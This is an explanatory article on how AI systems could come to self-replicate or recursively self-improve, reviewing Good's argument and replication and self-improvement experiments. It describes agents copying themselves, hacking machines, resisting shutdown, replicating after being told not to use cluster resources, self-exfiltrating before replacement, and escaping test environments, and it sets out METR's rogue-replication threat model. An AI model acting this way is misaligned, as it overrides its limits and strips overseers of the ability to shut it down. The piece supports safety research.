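# How current AI development could lead to self-replicating or self-improving systems, and when

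## What self-replication and self-improvement mean for AI

An AI system replicates itself when it sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. It improves itself when it helps to produce a better version of itself, and the improvement is recursive if the better version is also better at producing the next one. For decades both ideas were theoretical because no program could do much of either. By 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The endpoint of such a process would be superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

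*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of an expert workshop held in July 2025, describes two interpretations of the same facts. Some observers see the first stage of a feedback loop, while others see a mundane extension of older software tools, much as spreadsheets replaced paper. Judging between them requires knowing how developers make a model and which parts of that work a model could take over.

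### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. It is a neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run a copy.

The first stage is pretraining. The network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous dataset, and a training program adjusts the weights slightly after each error. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not yet a dependable assistant. Training runs can take three months or more, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of the data, specialist staff and computing power for a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars.

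Post-training comes next, and much of it uses reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the successful patterns more likely. Nobody has to grade by hand when a machine can check the answer, as with a maths problem or code that must pass tests. Eryk Salvaggio, otherwise a sceptic, credits training with machine-checked answers with much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics (*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Since early 2025, progress has come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, rather than from model size alone.

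The developer then puts the model inside a scaffold, the ordinary program that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls this program the harness. The survey counts a model running in a loop with tools and memory as an agent, but not a bare model that answers once.

Before releasing a system, the developer tests what it can do and how dangerous it is, and the results can affect what the public gets. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards to block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards removed and went only to a small number of trusted partners.

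Toner and colleagues report that a developer's own researchers have often worked with a model for a while before the public sees it. This matters because each generation of models helps to build the next one before its own public release.

Human staff are involved at every stage. Toner and colleagues divide the work roughly in two. Research scientists think up hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide who gets computing power. Research engineers write code, monitor runs, fix bugs, and build datasets and practice environments. Engineering is the more automated half. By May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Staff mainly kept the work that requires research taste, which meant choosing problems, deciding how far to trust a result, and stopping unproductive lines of work.

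Developers also need chips for experiments, the final training run, serving customers, and now running the agents that do research. An AI system that takes over an engineer's job does not give the developer more chips.

### Good's argument

The idea that this process might run by itself goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the cost, and then, for a little more, one with that of a baby Newton. The builders would then educate this last machine, "teach it its own construction", and ask it for a larger and far more economical machine.

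The famous version came three years later, in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and expected machines to design all the later ones. The core passage, which Chalmers (2010) quotes and analyzes in *The Singularity*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, the machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Quotations often leave out the end of that sentence, which Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes. There Good adds the condition that the machine must be "docile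 enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The passage is three sentences long and holds at least five premises.

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine does it better than any person.
3. The machine uses that ability, and someone or something builds what it designs.
4. Each better machine is in turn a better designer, by enough to keep the series going.
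5. The steps add up to an intelligence far above the human level.

The second premise follows from Good's definition, but the first needs empirical evidence because a machine that outperforms everyone at everything would already be an extraordinary achievement. The definition makes that need easy to overlook.

The fourth matters most. Good never states it outright, and Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the text only implies that each machine creates the next. This step assumes that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis. The thesis could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because intelligent systems are not necessarily good designers, or because returns diminish. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence yields a 5% gain in the next generation,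 then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would keep improving forever, but the total gain would approach only about 21%.

The third premise covers the step from "could design" to "there would be". Chalmers uses the word "defeaters" for anything that stops a system from using an ability it has, whether a disaster, a lack of inclination or deliberate prevention. Good had already noted in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Good also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that there was none.

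Chalmers amended the argument so that the loop can start from an ability that amplifies itself, even without general intelligence. Programming skill is one example, since a system that programs well can write one that programs still better. This is much closer to present practice than Good's starting point, a machine superior at everything, because today's developers start from models that are unusually strong at code. Whether other abilities would rise along with programming skill is a separate and substantive question.

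### Three things called self-improvement

The word "self-improvement" covers at least three activities, which differ in what changes, how long the change lasts and what it costs.

An agent's scaffold consists of text and code, so the agent can read it, edit it and run the edited version within minutes, and the edits can accumulate indefinitely. Chen and colleagues regard this as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. But the underlying model stays the same, and better instructions can only draw out abilities it already has.

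A system can also change its weights. An agent cannot usefully edit billions of numbers by hand, so in practice the weights are changed through training. The model produces its own problems, answers or grades and is then trained further on them. Because the improvement is in the weights, it is present wherever the model runs. However, it is limited by the quality of the training signal the model produces, and the training requires chips. Published systems already make both kinds of change on a limited scale.

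The third activity is research to produce the next model. AI systems propose hypotheses, run experiments and look for better training methods. The result is a different model, and the system that did the research need not change.

All three depend on something to judge what counts as better, which may be a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. In nearly all the papers that Chen and colleagues collected, an automatic signal guides the improvement, while people audit the outcome and decide what to deploy. Systems that generate, check and apply their own changes with no human review are rare in the published literature, although the survey covers work inside leading companies only to the extent that those companies publish it.

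Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. For a scaffold edit, it is one agent. For automated research, it is closer to a whole company, with its models, staff, data and chips, so it is misleading to describe a machine rewriting its own mind. Writers also use the term differently. Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and said in June 2026 that it had not yet reached that point. Ord applies the phrase even where humans still do almost all of the work. Recursive self-improvement is therefore already under way in Ord's sense but not in Anthropic's, even if both agree on the facts.

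### Why copying is a different ability

Self-replication makes more copies of a system without improving it. To copy a model onto another machine, a program needs access to the file of weights, suitable chips and some way to keep the copy running, but it needs no new idea about how to make a better model. Computer worms have spread across networks for decades with little or no intelligence. Chalmers similarly argues that biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence all the time but is not obviously an "extendible method", because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children.

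Conversely, a system could design an excellent successor inside a sealed data centre without copying itself anywhere. The obstacles to copying are computer security, money and the vigilance of whoever owns the machines, while the obstacle to improvement is the difficulty of research. Success at one is therefore weak evidence about the other.

The number of copies of a model that can run at once links self-replication to self-improvement. Developers routinely run many copies of a model. This is not self-replication, because people decide to do it and supply the machines, but it means that a model with expert research skill could do the work of many researchers at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that, if such systems cost about as much to run as today's, one frontier developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Ord warns against confusing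 this with rising intelligence. Models of self-improvement often track how much AI labour a given stock of chips supports, so the growth they describe is a "labour explosion".

### The routes, premise by premise

Each route to a self-replicating or self-improving system is a series of steps, all of which must succeed. The first route ends with AI systems that persist outside their developer's control.

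1. An agent can get hold of its own weights, or those of another capable model.
2. It can gain the use of suitable chips elsewhere, by paying or by breaking in.
3. It can install and start a working copy there without human help.
4. Something leads it to try, whether an instruction or a tendency left by training.
5. The copies find new machines at least as fast as people shut the old ones down.

Self-modification needs fewer outside resources and leans more heavily on measurement.

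1. An agent can alter its own scaffold or weights.
2. It can tell real improvements from changes that merely score well.
3. The improvements make it better at finding further improvements.
4. The gains continue instead of levelling off at the limits of the original model.

Automated research runs through the developer's ordinary work.

1. AI systems take over the engineering.
2. They take over the research as well, including the judgement about what to try.
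3. The extra labour speeds up progress even though chips, data and the length of training runs hold it back.
4. Each new generation adds more research labour than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas uses up.

Superintelligence takes a further step from any of these.

1. The gains spread from coding and AI research to nearly all intellectual work.
2. No ceiling lies just above the best human performance.
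3. The gains last long enough to cover the distance.
4. No disaster, decision or deliberate prevention stops the process first.

Copying alone cannot produce this last chain, because a million copies of a model have only that model's abilities, plus whatever they gain from working in parallel. The first route therefore reaches superintelligence only if the copies also take up one of the other two. Copying could still be harmful. Chan and colleagues worry about persistent networks of AI systems, outside their operators' infrastructure, that people would struggle to contain. Automated research does not require any system to escape or misbehave, and companies are trying to bring about every step of it.

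### When it starts and how fast it goes

The question "When will it happen?" covers both a date and a speed. Chalmers gives each a separate time limit. In his premises, human-level AI arrives "before long", meaning within centuries, and each later stage follows "soon after", meaning within decades. A person can be confident about one limit without having a view on the other.

Good's record shows why the separation is useful. In his 1962 essay, he guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978. By Chalmers's account, he predicted one by 2000 in his 1965 paper. Both dates passed without one, which counts against Good's ability to forecast when the process would start but isn't evidence of how fast it would go once such a machine existed.

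The speed of self-improvement depends partly on how long each round takes, which Ord calls the generation time. In a thought experiment that Chalmers takes from earlier writers, AI designers double their own speed with every generation. The first generation takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and infinitely many generations fit within four years, although physical limits would stop the acceleration before then. If instead every new model needs a three-month training run, there can be only four successive generations a year, however capable the designers are. Progress could still be very fast, because each generation might be a large improvement, but Ord shows that it cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving one model through post-training, but Chan and colleagues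 consider it unclear how far that will go.

So an early start could be followed by a slow climb, in which AI systems do most of the work for years while people still set directions and human review slows the rest, and a late start could be followed by a sudden one. Any date for the start also depends on how it is defined. The first AI-written training code, the first month in which AI systems did most of the research, and the first model built with no human decisions are different events, and years could separate them.

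## Systems that copy themselves: what it takes and what tests show

Self-replication is the easiest of these routes to test because each trial either produces a working copy on another machine or doesn't. The results are hard to compare, though, because the testers gave different amounts of help. In each of the main tests published by late 2026, the researchers supplied some of what a full escape needs, such as the weights or the machine, and tested whether the system could do the rest.

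*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) divides autonomous replication into exfiltration and adaptation, which roughly mean getting a system's files out and getting them to work in new surroundings. The evidence for adaptation is much stronger than the evidence for exfiltration.

### Installing a working copy

The best-known early demonstration came from Fudan University in Shanghai. For *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) wrote a simple scaffold that let a model type commands on a Linux computer, and combined it with 32 openly available models. Each system ran inside a container, a walled-off space on a server that behaves much like a separate computer. The researchers told each system to create a running copy of itself in a second container.

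To do that, the agent had to log in to a service that allocated the second container, move its files there, install missing software, start the model and start the scaffold. The team supplied the login key but no procedure, and deliberately left some necessary packages off the list of required software. A trial counted as a success only if the model and the scaffold both ran in the new container and the copy answered a greeting. Larger models had two hours to finish, and smaller ones had 40 minutes.

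Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two, one using Mistral-Large and the other Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded seven times each. A system using Qwen2.5-14B, which is small enough for a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times. Success rates rose with scores on LiveBench, a broad benchmark of general ability (the correlation was 0.69), and no system scoring below about 39 succeeded. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, and the strongest of them ranked well below the best closed models of the time.

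OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached a more reassuring conclusion shortly before, finding that their own models could complete only a few of the key sub-tasks. Pan and colleagues think the companies' scaffolds failed to draw out what the models could do, but the companies had not described the scaffolds in enough detail for anyone to check. Pan and colleagues may be right, but the tasks also differed. For example, Google's agents had to get a machine on a commercial cloud platform, whereas the Fudan agents received a key to a prepared container on the same physical server.

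The Fudan result shows that models from 2024 met one requirement, since they could install a running copy of themselves on a machine that was ready for them. In follow-up trials, a single system also coped with some machines that were not ready. The researchers removed basic software, occupied the network ports the copy needed and filled the disk. The system still got a copy running, in some cases by stopping other services or deleting files it found on the target.

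### Getting hold of the weights

Pan and colleagues mainly chose open models because a closed model cannot fully copy itself. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, and users reach it over the internet. An agent built on it can copy its scaffold to a new machine, but the copy still sends every request to the developer, who can cut it off. A copy needs the model's weights to keep running if the developer objects.

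In the Fudan trials, the file containing the model's weights was in a folder on the agent's own machine. This is normal for an open model, whose weights anyone can download. The developer's security protects the weights of a closed frontier model, so an agent would have to defeat that security, or a person would have to steal or leak the file. None of the main replication tests had a frontier model take its own weights from its developer's real servers.

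An agent can also install another model's weights instead of copying its own, which requires fewer resources. Palisade Research, a security research lab, tested this in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). Agents had to find another computer's weaknesses on their own, break in, and set up a working agent there. Agents built on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied their own weights. Claude and GPT agents have no access to theirs, so they installed Qwen's.

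Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in about 5% of attempts in May 2025. Among the agents that did copy themselves, the one using Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on a single high-end chip, succeeded in 33% of attempts, and one using the larger Qwen3.5-122B in 6% to 19%.

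The 81% figure therefore measures how often Opus could break into a vulnerable computer and install a different company's model. The installed agent has Qwen's abilities, so its own attempts to spread would start from Qwen's success rate. Under the Fudan definition, which requires a copy to have the same functionality as the original, Opus did not replicate. A looser definition would count any chain of agents that carries the same instructions from machine to machine, and defenders would probably care about that one.

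The further open models trail closed ones, the more an agent loses by switching to an open model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, put the gap at four to eight months. If the gap stays that small, securing the weights of the newest closed models delays replication but does not prevent it.

### Finding a machine and paying for it

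An agent outside its developer's control would have to obtain chips by breaking into computers or by paying. Palisade's experiment tested the first method under conditions that favoured the agents, since the targets had weak defences and the researchers told the agents which machines to attack. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert O'Reilly points out that the servers contained deliberately placed vulnerabilities, and that malware has copied itself between machines for decades. The experiment was new in that the copied software included a language model.

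That addition also makes replication harder. A traditional worm is a small program that can run on almost any computer, whereas a language model is a large file that needs a powerful graphics chip. Palisade's researchers acknowledge that a real rogue agent would have to find vulnerable machines with suitable chips by itself, and that hardened defences would stop most attempts immediately. They expect these barriers to weaken as agents get better at hacking, though defenders can use the same agents to find and fix security holes.

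In one run, an agent using Qwen3.6-27B moved between computers in the United States, Canada, Finland and India, leaving a working copy in each country. Each successful hop took about 50 minutes. Removing those copies would have required cooperation in all four countries.

The UK AI Security Institute has tested the paying route and several others with a benchmark called RepliBench. Its 20 evaluations cover areas such as obtaining weights and computing power, replicating onto that computing power, and persisting there. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

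The leading models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worst at replicating onto the new machines and keeping access to them. Both other results differ from this, most likely because the test conditions differed. The Fudan agents replicated well with much weaker models, but the Fudan team had prepared a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists identity checks for cloud computing among the steps that models could not reliably complete, whereas the UK institute had simplified its purchasing tasks. The institute warns that success on RepliBench does not guarantee success at the equivalent action in the real world, and in late 2025 it judged that models were unlikely to succeed there.

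An agent that averages 60% across separate tasks also has much less than a 60% chance of escaping, because it has to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If there were four stages, each with an independent 60% chance of success, the agent would get through all four about 13% of the time. Being able to retry would improve those odds, unless a failed attempt alerted someone. Still, the jump in Palisade's results from about 5% to 81% within a year suggests that any score from summer 2025 understates what late-2026 models can do.

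### Copying without an instruction to copy

The Fudan team's main trials and Palisade's experiment both began with an instruction to replicate, so they measured ability and do not show whether an agent would ever try to replicate unprompted.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes an experiment that addresses that question more directly. Each agent ran as an online service on a cluster of machines and was told to bring its workload back to a healthy level when requests piled up. It had a manual and permissions for managing the cluster, but its instructions did not mention copying. The lab tested 21 model configurations ten times each, and ten of the configurations launched at least one copy of themselves in every trial.

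Starting extra copies of an overloaded service is what a competent human operator would do, and ordinary data-centre software does it automatically, so a high replication rate here is mostly a sign that the agent understood its job. The number of copies is more informative. Qwen2.5-72B and QwQ-32B made more copies than the task required in every trial, as did Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode switched off, while the Claude models never did. The lab concludes that capability alone does not determine risk, and the comparison supports this, since the Claude models were at least as capable as the Qwen ones. Closed models also had an easier task, because they copied no weights.

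The lab then told four of the models that they were not permitted to consume or interfere with any cluster resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating entirely, and the replication rate of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 90% to 20%. Qwen3-32B without reasoning still replicated in 90% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4 replicated in every trial, which is hard to reconcile with the lab's verdict that its behaviour indicated minimal risk. It made no more copies than the task needed, but it had been told not to use any cluster resources.

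Finally, the lab added a warning that it would shut down and replace any agent that failed. The replication rate of o4-mini rose from 20% to 30%, or from two trials in ten to three. The lab describes this one-trial increase as a greater willingness to break constraints under survival pressure.

Pan and colleagues report a more dramatic case, which they call self-exfiltration without explicit instructions. An agent read a notice that a new version would replace it and that the old one would shut down permanently, then copied itself to another machine. However, the researchers had told it to "try to maintain the system's persistent operation", a goal that copying would serve, and the notice gave the risk of self-replication as the reason for the upgrade. The case is a good example of how an innocent-looking order can lead to replication, but weak evidence that agents tend to replicate without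 one.

The UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as measured ability rose steeply. Palisade notes that frontier agents have attempted to copy themselves or their weights in other controlled evaluations, typically after a specific trigger in the situation. Escaping a test environment is also different from replicating. In 2026, a large group of OpenAI's internal agents left their isolated security tests and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but Chan and colleagues do not mention self-replication in their account of the incident.

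### Surviving a shutdown

A copy does little to help an agent escape if it is soon deleted. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Shanghai cluster experiment with an automated process that kept removing the agent's running instances. The agent was told to keep its service continuously available. Adding instances to the existing group had no lasting effect, because the process kept shrinking that group. The agent had to notice this and set up a separate group.

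Of the 21 configurations, 18 launched at least one new instance in at least one trial, but only seven completed the move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate at 70%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 40%. Mistral-Small launched new instances in every trial but never moved. Qwen2.5-72B had a similar record. In one trial that Liu and colleagues describe, it restored its nine instances, then restored them again when the number fell. Other agents replicated more than they needed to. One, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, set up a stable replacement, then created another because the original group was still shrinking.

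These models were therefore much better at copying themselves than at surviving. They all date from mid-2025 or earlier, although the same publication tests newer models, including GPT-5.2, for other risks. The survival test was also mild. The agents had permission to create new groups, and the process that threatened them didn't search for the replacements, which a human administrator could also have deleted.

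In a similar test, run only once, Pan and colleagues told an agent to prevent anyone from killing its process, and it set up an automatic restart. When they stopped the process by hand, a new instance started at once. This protects an agent from someone who stops its process, but not from someone who switches off the machine. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that researchers had demonstrated persistence only in certain laboratory settings.

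### The rogue replication threat model

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023 and has given the fullest account of how these abilities might together lead to a disaster. METR (2024) describes a scenario in which AI agents begin to operate outside anyone's control, acquire money and chips, multiply, and eventually cause large-scale harm. The agents could spread across hidden clusters of machines, which authorities would struggle to find and shut down.

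METR is concerned about self-replication mainly because it takes away shutdown, the usual remedy for an AI system's other faults. In its view, a system with harmful tendencies can do only limited damage while people can easily catch it and turn it off, and replication removes that limit.

METR's researchers disagreed about whether rogue agents would reach a dangerous size, which they set at more than 10,000 H100 equivalents (the H100 is a high-end AI chip made by Nvidia). Much of that disagreement was about growth. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), which describes increasing levels of agent independence, states that persistence becomes practical when agents make copies faster than others take them down. An agent at that level treats every machine as disposable and persists through its line of copies.

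Money sets the pace for copies that rent their machines. The following numbers are an illustration and not an estimate. Suppose a copy costs $1,500 a month to run, which would pay for one chip at about two dollars an hour, and earns $2,000. It has $500 left over, so three copies can together fund a fourth, and the population grows by a third each month. If monthly earnings are *e* and monthly costs are *c*, and the copies spend everything on expansion, their number is multiplied each month by

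*e* / *c* = 2,000 / 1,500 ≈ 1.33

and it doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.33, or about 2.4 months. Starting from three copies, it would take a little over two years to reach 10,000. That would match METR's threshold if each copy needed one H100, though a large model needs several.

The result is very sensitive to small changes. If earnings fall to $1,200, the multiplier drops to 0.8 and the population halves about every three months. Takedowns also lower the multiplier. If a share *d* of the copies disappears each month before earning anything, the multiplier becomes (1 − *d*) × *e* / *c*. With the original figures, removing 10% of the copies a month lengthens the doubling time to 3.8 months. Removing 25% cancels the profit margin and stops growth, so defenders do not have to find every copy.

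Earnings per copy will probably also fall as the population grows, because the copies compete for the same work or victims. If the whole market is worth $3 million a month, it can support at most 2,000 copies at $1,500 each, however quickly the first few hundred multiplied.

Copies that hack into machines pay no rent, and could spread much faster. Palisade built a public simulator from its measured success rates and replication times. In it, Opus produces 13,000 copies within twelve hours, which implies a doubling about every 53 minutes. But the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets as weak as those in the experiment, and Palisade presents the result as an upper limit. It also appears to assume that every copy hacks as well as Opus, although the copies in the experiment ran on Qwen. The actual spread would depend on how many attempts a copy could make before someone removed it.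 A copy needs about three attempts on average to replace itself at a 33% success rate, and one or two at 81%.

### Whether copying is dangerous by itself

A common reply to METR's model is that the ability to copy is not dangerous without resources and harmful aims. Without income or a stolen machine, a copy stops running once it can't pay for a server. If it has no harmful aims, it just does what the original did on another machine. The Shanghai experiments fit this reply fairly well, since the Claude models replicated in every ordinary trial but made only as many copies as the task needed and caused no harm.

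The part about resources seems right, and the arithmetic above shows how much depends on it. The part about aims is less reassuring, because a person can easily write an aim into the instructions. Palisade treats deliberate release by humans as a separate threat from agents that act on their own initiative, and expects that even people with few resources may soon be able to deploy self-replicating agents. The outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals automating known hacking techniques than about an AI system getting out of control.

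A population of copies can also be harmful without a malicious aim. While following instructions, the agents in the cluster experiments made surplus copies and the Fudan agent deleted files. If such an agent were outside anyone's control, a badly specified instruction would be enough to keep it copying itself.

The absence of spontaneous attempts is evidence that current models lack a strong tendency to escape. We can infer little from it about what they would do if someone instructed them to escape, and the fast-rising success rates are relevant to that question.

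### Why escaped copies would not get smarter

Many copies of a model can serve as a research workforce inside a developer's data centre. Copies scattered over rented or stolen machines would need nearly all their chips just to run, leaving too little computing power for the experiments and long final training run needed to make a new model.

In the earlier illustration, ten thousand copies that each cleared $500 a month would together save $5 million a month. If a new frontier model cost $200 million, at the low end of "hundreds of millions", they would need 40 months to pay for it and would have to stop expanding in the meantime. By then, developers would be several model generations ahead. Scattered machines are also badly suited to training such a model, because large training runs depend on very fast connections between chips.

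Escaped copies could still improve in ways that take fewer resources. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes its highest level as an agent that funds itself, replicates, and also revises its own code and tools, testing each change before adopting it. These revisions could make the copies better at earning money or avoiding detection, but like any scaffold edit, they would leave the model itself unchanged.

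The copies could also replace their model whenever a developer published the weights of a better one. Palisade's Claude and GPT agents have already shown the necessary ability by installing a model other than their own. A rogue population that did this would become more capable at roughly the pace of the best open models without doing any AI research, though it would depend on the developers it had escaped from, or their competitors, to release those models.

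## Systems that rewrite their own code, tools and weights

An agent can improve its own scaffold by proposing a change, testing the changed version, keeping that version if it scores better, and starting the next round from it. Engineers have long tuned other software this way. A rising score alone does not make the process recursive, so it also matters what changed, what the next round inherits, whether the system has become better at improving itself, and when the gains level off.

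### From proof to testing

The strictest version of the idea dates from 2003, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program searches for proofs using axioms that describe its hardware, initial code and goal. It must also prove that it would gain nothing by continuing to look for a different rewrite, so any rewrite it accepts is the best available. Because the proof searcher is part of the code, the machine could in principle also improve how it searches for improvements.

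The guarantee covers only changes that the machine can prove useful, and an agent built on a language model can prove this for hardly any. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a tool that runs tests to a coding agent. A tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another, even though adding it sounds like an obvious improvement. The effect depends on how a huge neural network responds to the tool, and in practice people find that out by running the agent with it.

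Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the proof with a benchmark score, which made self-improvement practical. But unlike a proof, which would cover everything in the stated goal, a score is evidence only about the tasks in the test, and it may be wrong even about those.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts from one deliberately basic coding agent, which consists of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each round has five steps.

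1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. The strongest agents go on to 200.
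5. Any agent that still runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The last step departs from the simple loop, and it mattered. Twice in the line of agents that led to the eventual winner, in rounds 4 and 56, an agent scored lower than its parent, and a rule of keeping only improvements would have ended the line. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always edited the latest agent, one bad edit made later edits harder.

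After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source Python projects, up from 20% for the original agent. The improvements were changes a competent engineer might have made: viewing part of a file instead of all of it, replacing an exact piece of text, and making several attempts and having a model choose the best. They also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the run. With that model, the original scaffold solved 19% of tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

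The next round inherits only scaffold code. The model stayed the same throughout, and so did the archive and the rule for choosing parents, which the agents could not edit. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison run as evidence that the agents became better at improving themselves. In that run, the original agent made every edit, and it found improvements early on but they soon tapered off. This result fits their assumption that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at editing its own code. They leave open whether a longer run would have brought further improvement.

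### AlphaEvolve and weak feedback

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies a similar loop to programs other than itself. A person supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidate programs. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it, a language model then "mutates" some of the better programs found so far, and the evaluator scores the results. Only the top-ranked correct programs go back into the pool, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

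Some of these programs help to build AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite algorithmic advances from AlphaEvolve that cut the training time of language models by 1%. This is weak feedback, since a model that trains faster could power a later AlphaEvolve. A 90-day training run would finish about 22 hours early, and halving the training time would take about 69 successive 1% cuts. AlphaEvolve does not get better at finding these cuts unless someone gives it a better model.

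People also do more of the work than the description of the loop suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent months working out which constraints and scoring rules would guide it towards valid solutions.

### Stronger scaffolds in 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine started from an agent so basic that it was easy to improve in many ways. Newer experiments start from much stronger agents, so they are a harder test of the self-improvement loop.

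*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents ELITE, a system in which a coding agent rewrites itself without any measure of how well its new versions perform on tasks. In each round, the agent proposes seven changes and implements each in a separate copy of the same parent version. It then reads the seven programs, works out which of their ideas are compatible, and combines those ideas in a single new version. Automatic checks confirm only that the code runs and that the agent can still use its tools.

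With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ELITE raised the success rate from 60.0% to 85.6% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer software tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% from the same starting point. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor that judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do, reached 88.3%. Both had used results on the same 60 tasks to guide their search, so ELITE's score is more impressive than its third place suggests.

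Gains slowed quickly in the run that Ren and colleagues traced. The first accepted update raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four added only five points in total, with two drops along the way. Scores have to flatten as they approach 100%, but the share of remaining failures eliminated also fell, from 54% with the first update to 27% with the next four combined. Gains were more even when ELITE started from an established scaffold running Claude Opus 5.5; there, six updates raised the score from 71.7% to 83.3%.

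*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which improves an agent built for AI research tasks, such as training a model to do well on a given measure. Skill at these tasks is closer to the ability that recursive self-improvement needs. A second agent rewrites the first agent's code, and the system keeps a rewrite only if the new version scores higher on hidden data with the same budget.

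In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that the company's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the staff's agent on four benchmarks that had not been used in the selection, one of them in weather forecasting. Among other changes, the final agent no longer put the whole history of a project into every prompt, which made the typical prompt about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks and left more of the budget for further attempts.

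### Whether the improver gets better

The eight-day run does not show that AIDE² became better at improving itself. Each round started with a better research agent, but the staff's agent did all the rewriting, and it stayed the same throughout.

Srikanth and colleagues addressed this with what they call an ignition test. They made the best agent from the first half of the run the editor and compared it with the staff's agent in the same role. Both editors started with the same code to improve, and each had three runs of 50 rounds. Their average final grades were almost identical, at 0.780 for the evolved editor and 0.782 for the staff's. The evolved editor got close to its final grade after about 20 rounds instead of 40, which would be important if it held up. With only three runs each, Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive, and they say that enough runs to settle it would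 be prohibitively expensive.

Both editors finished close to the original run's 0.778. This may mean that little was left to gain from rewriting that model's scaffold, whichever editor did it.

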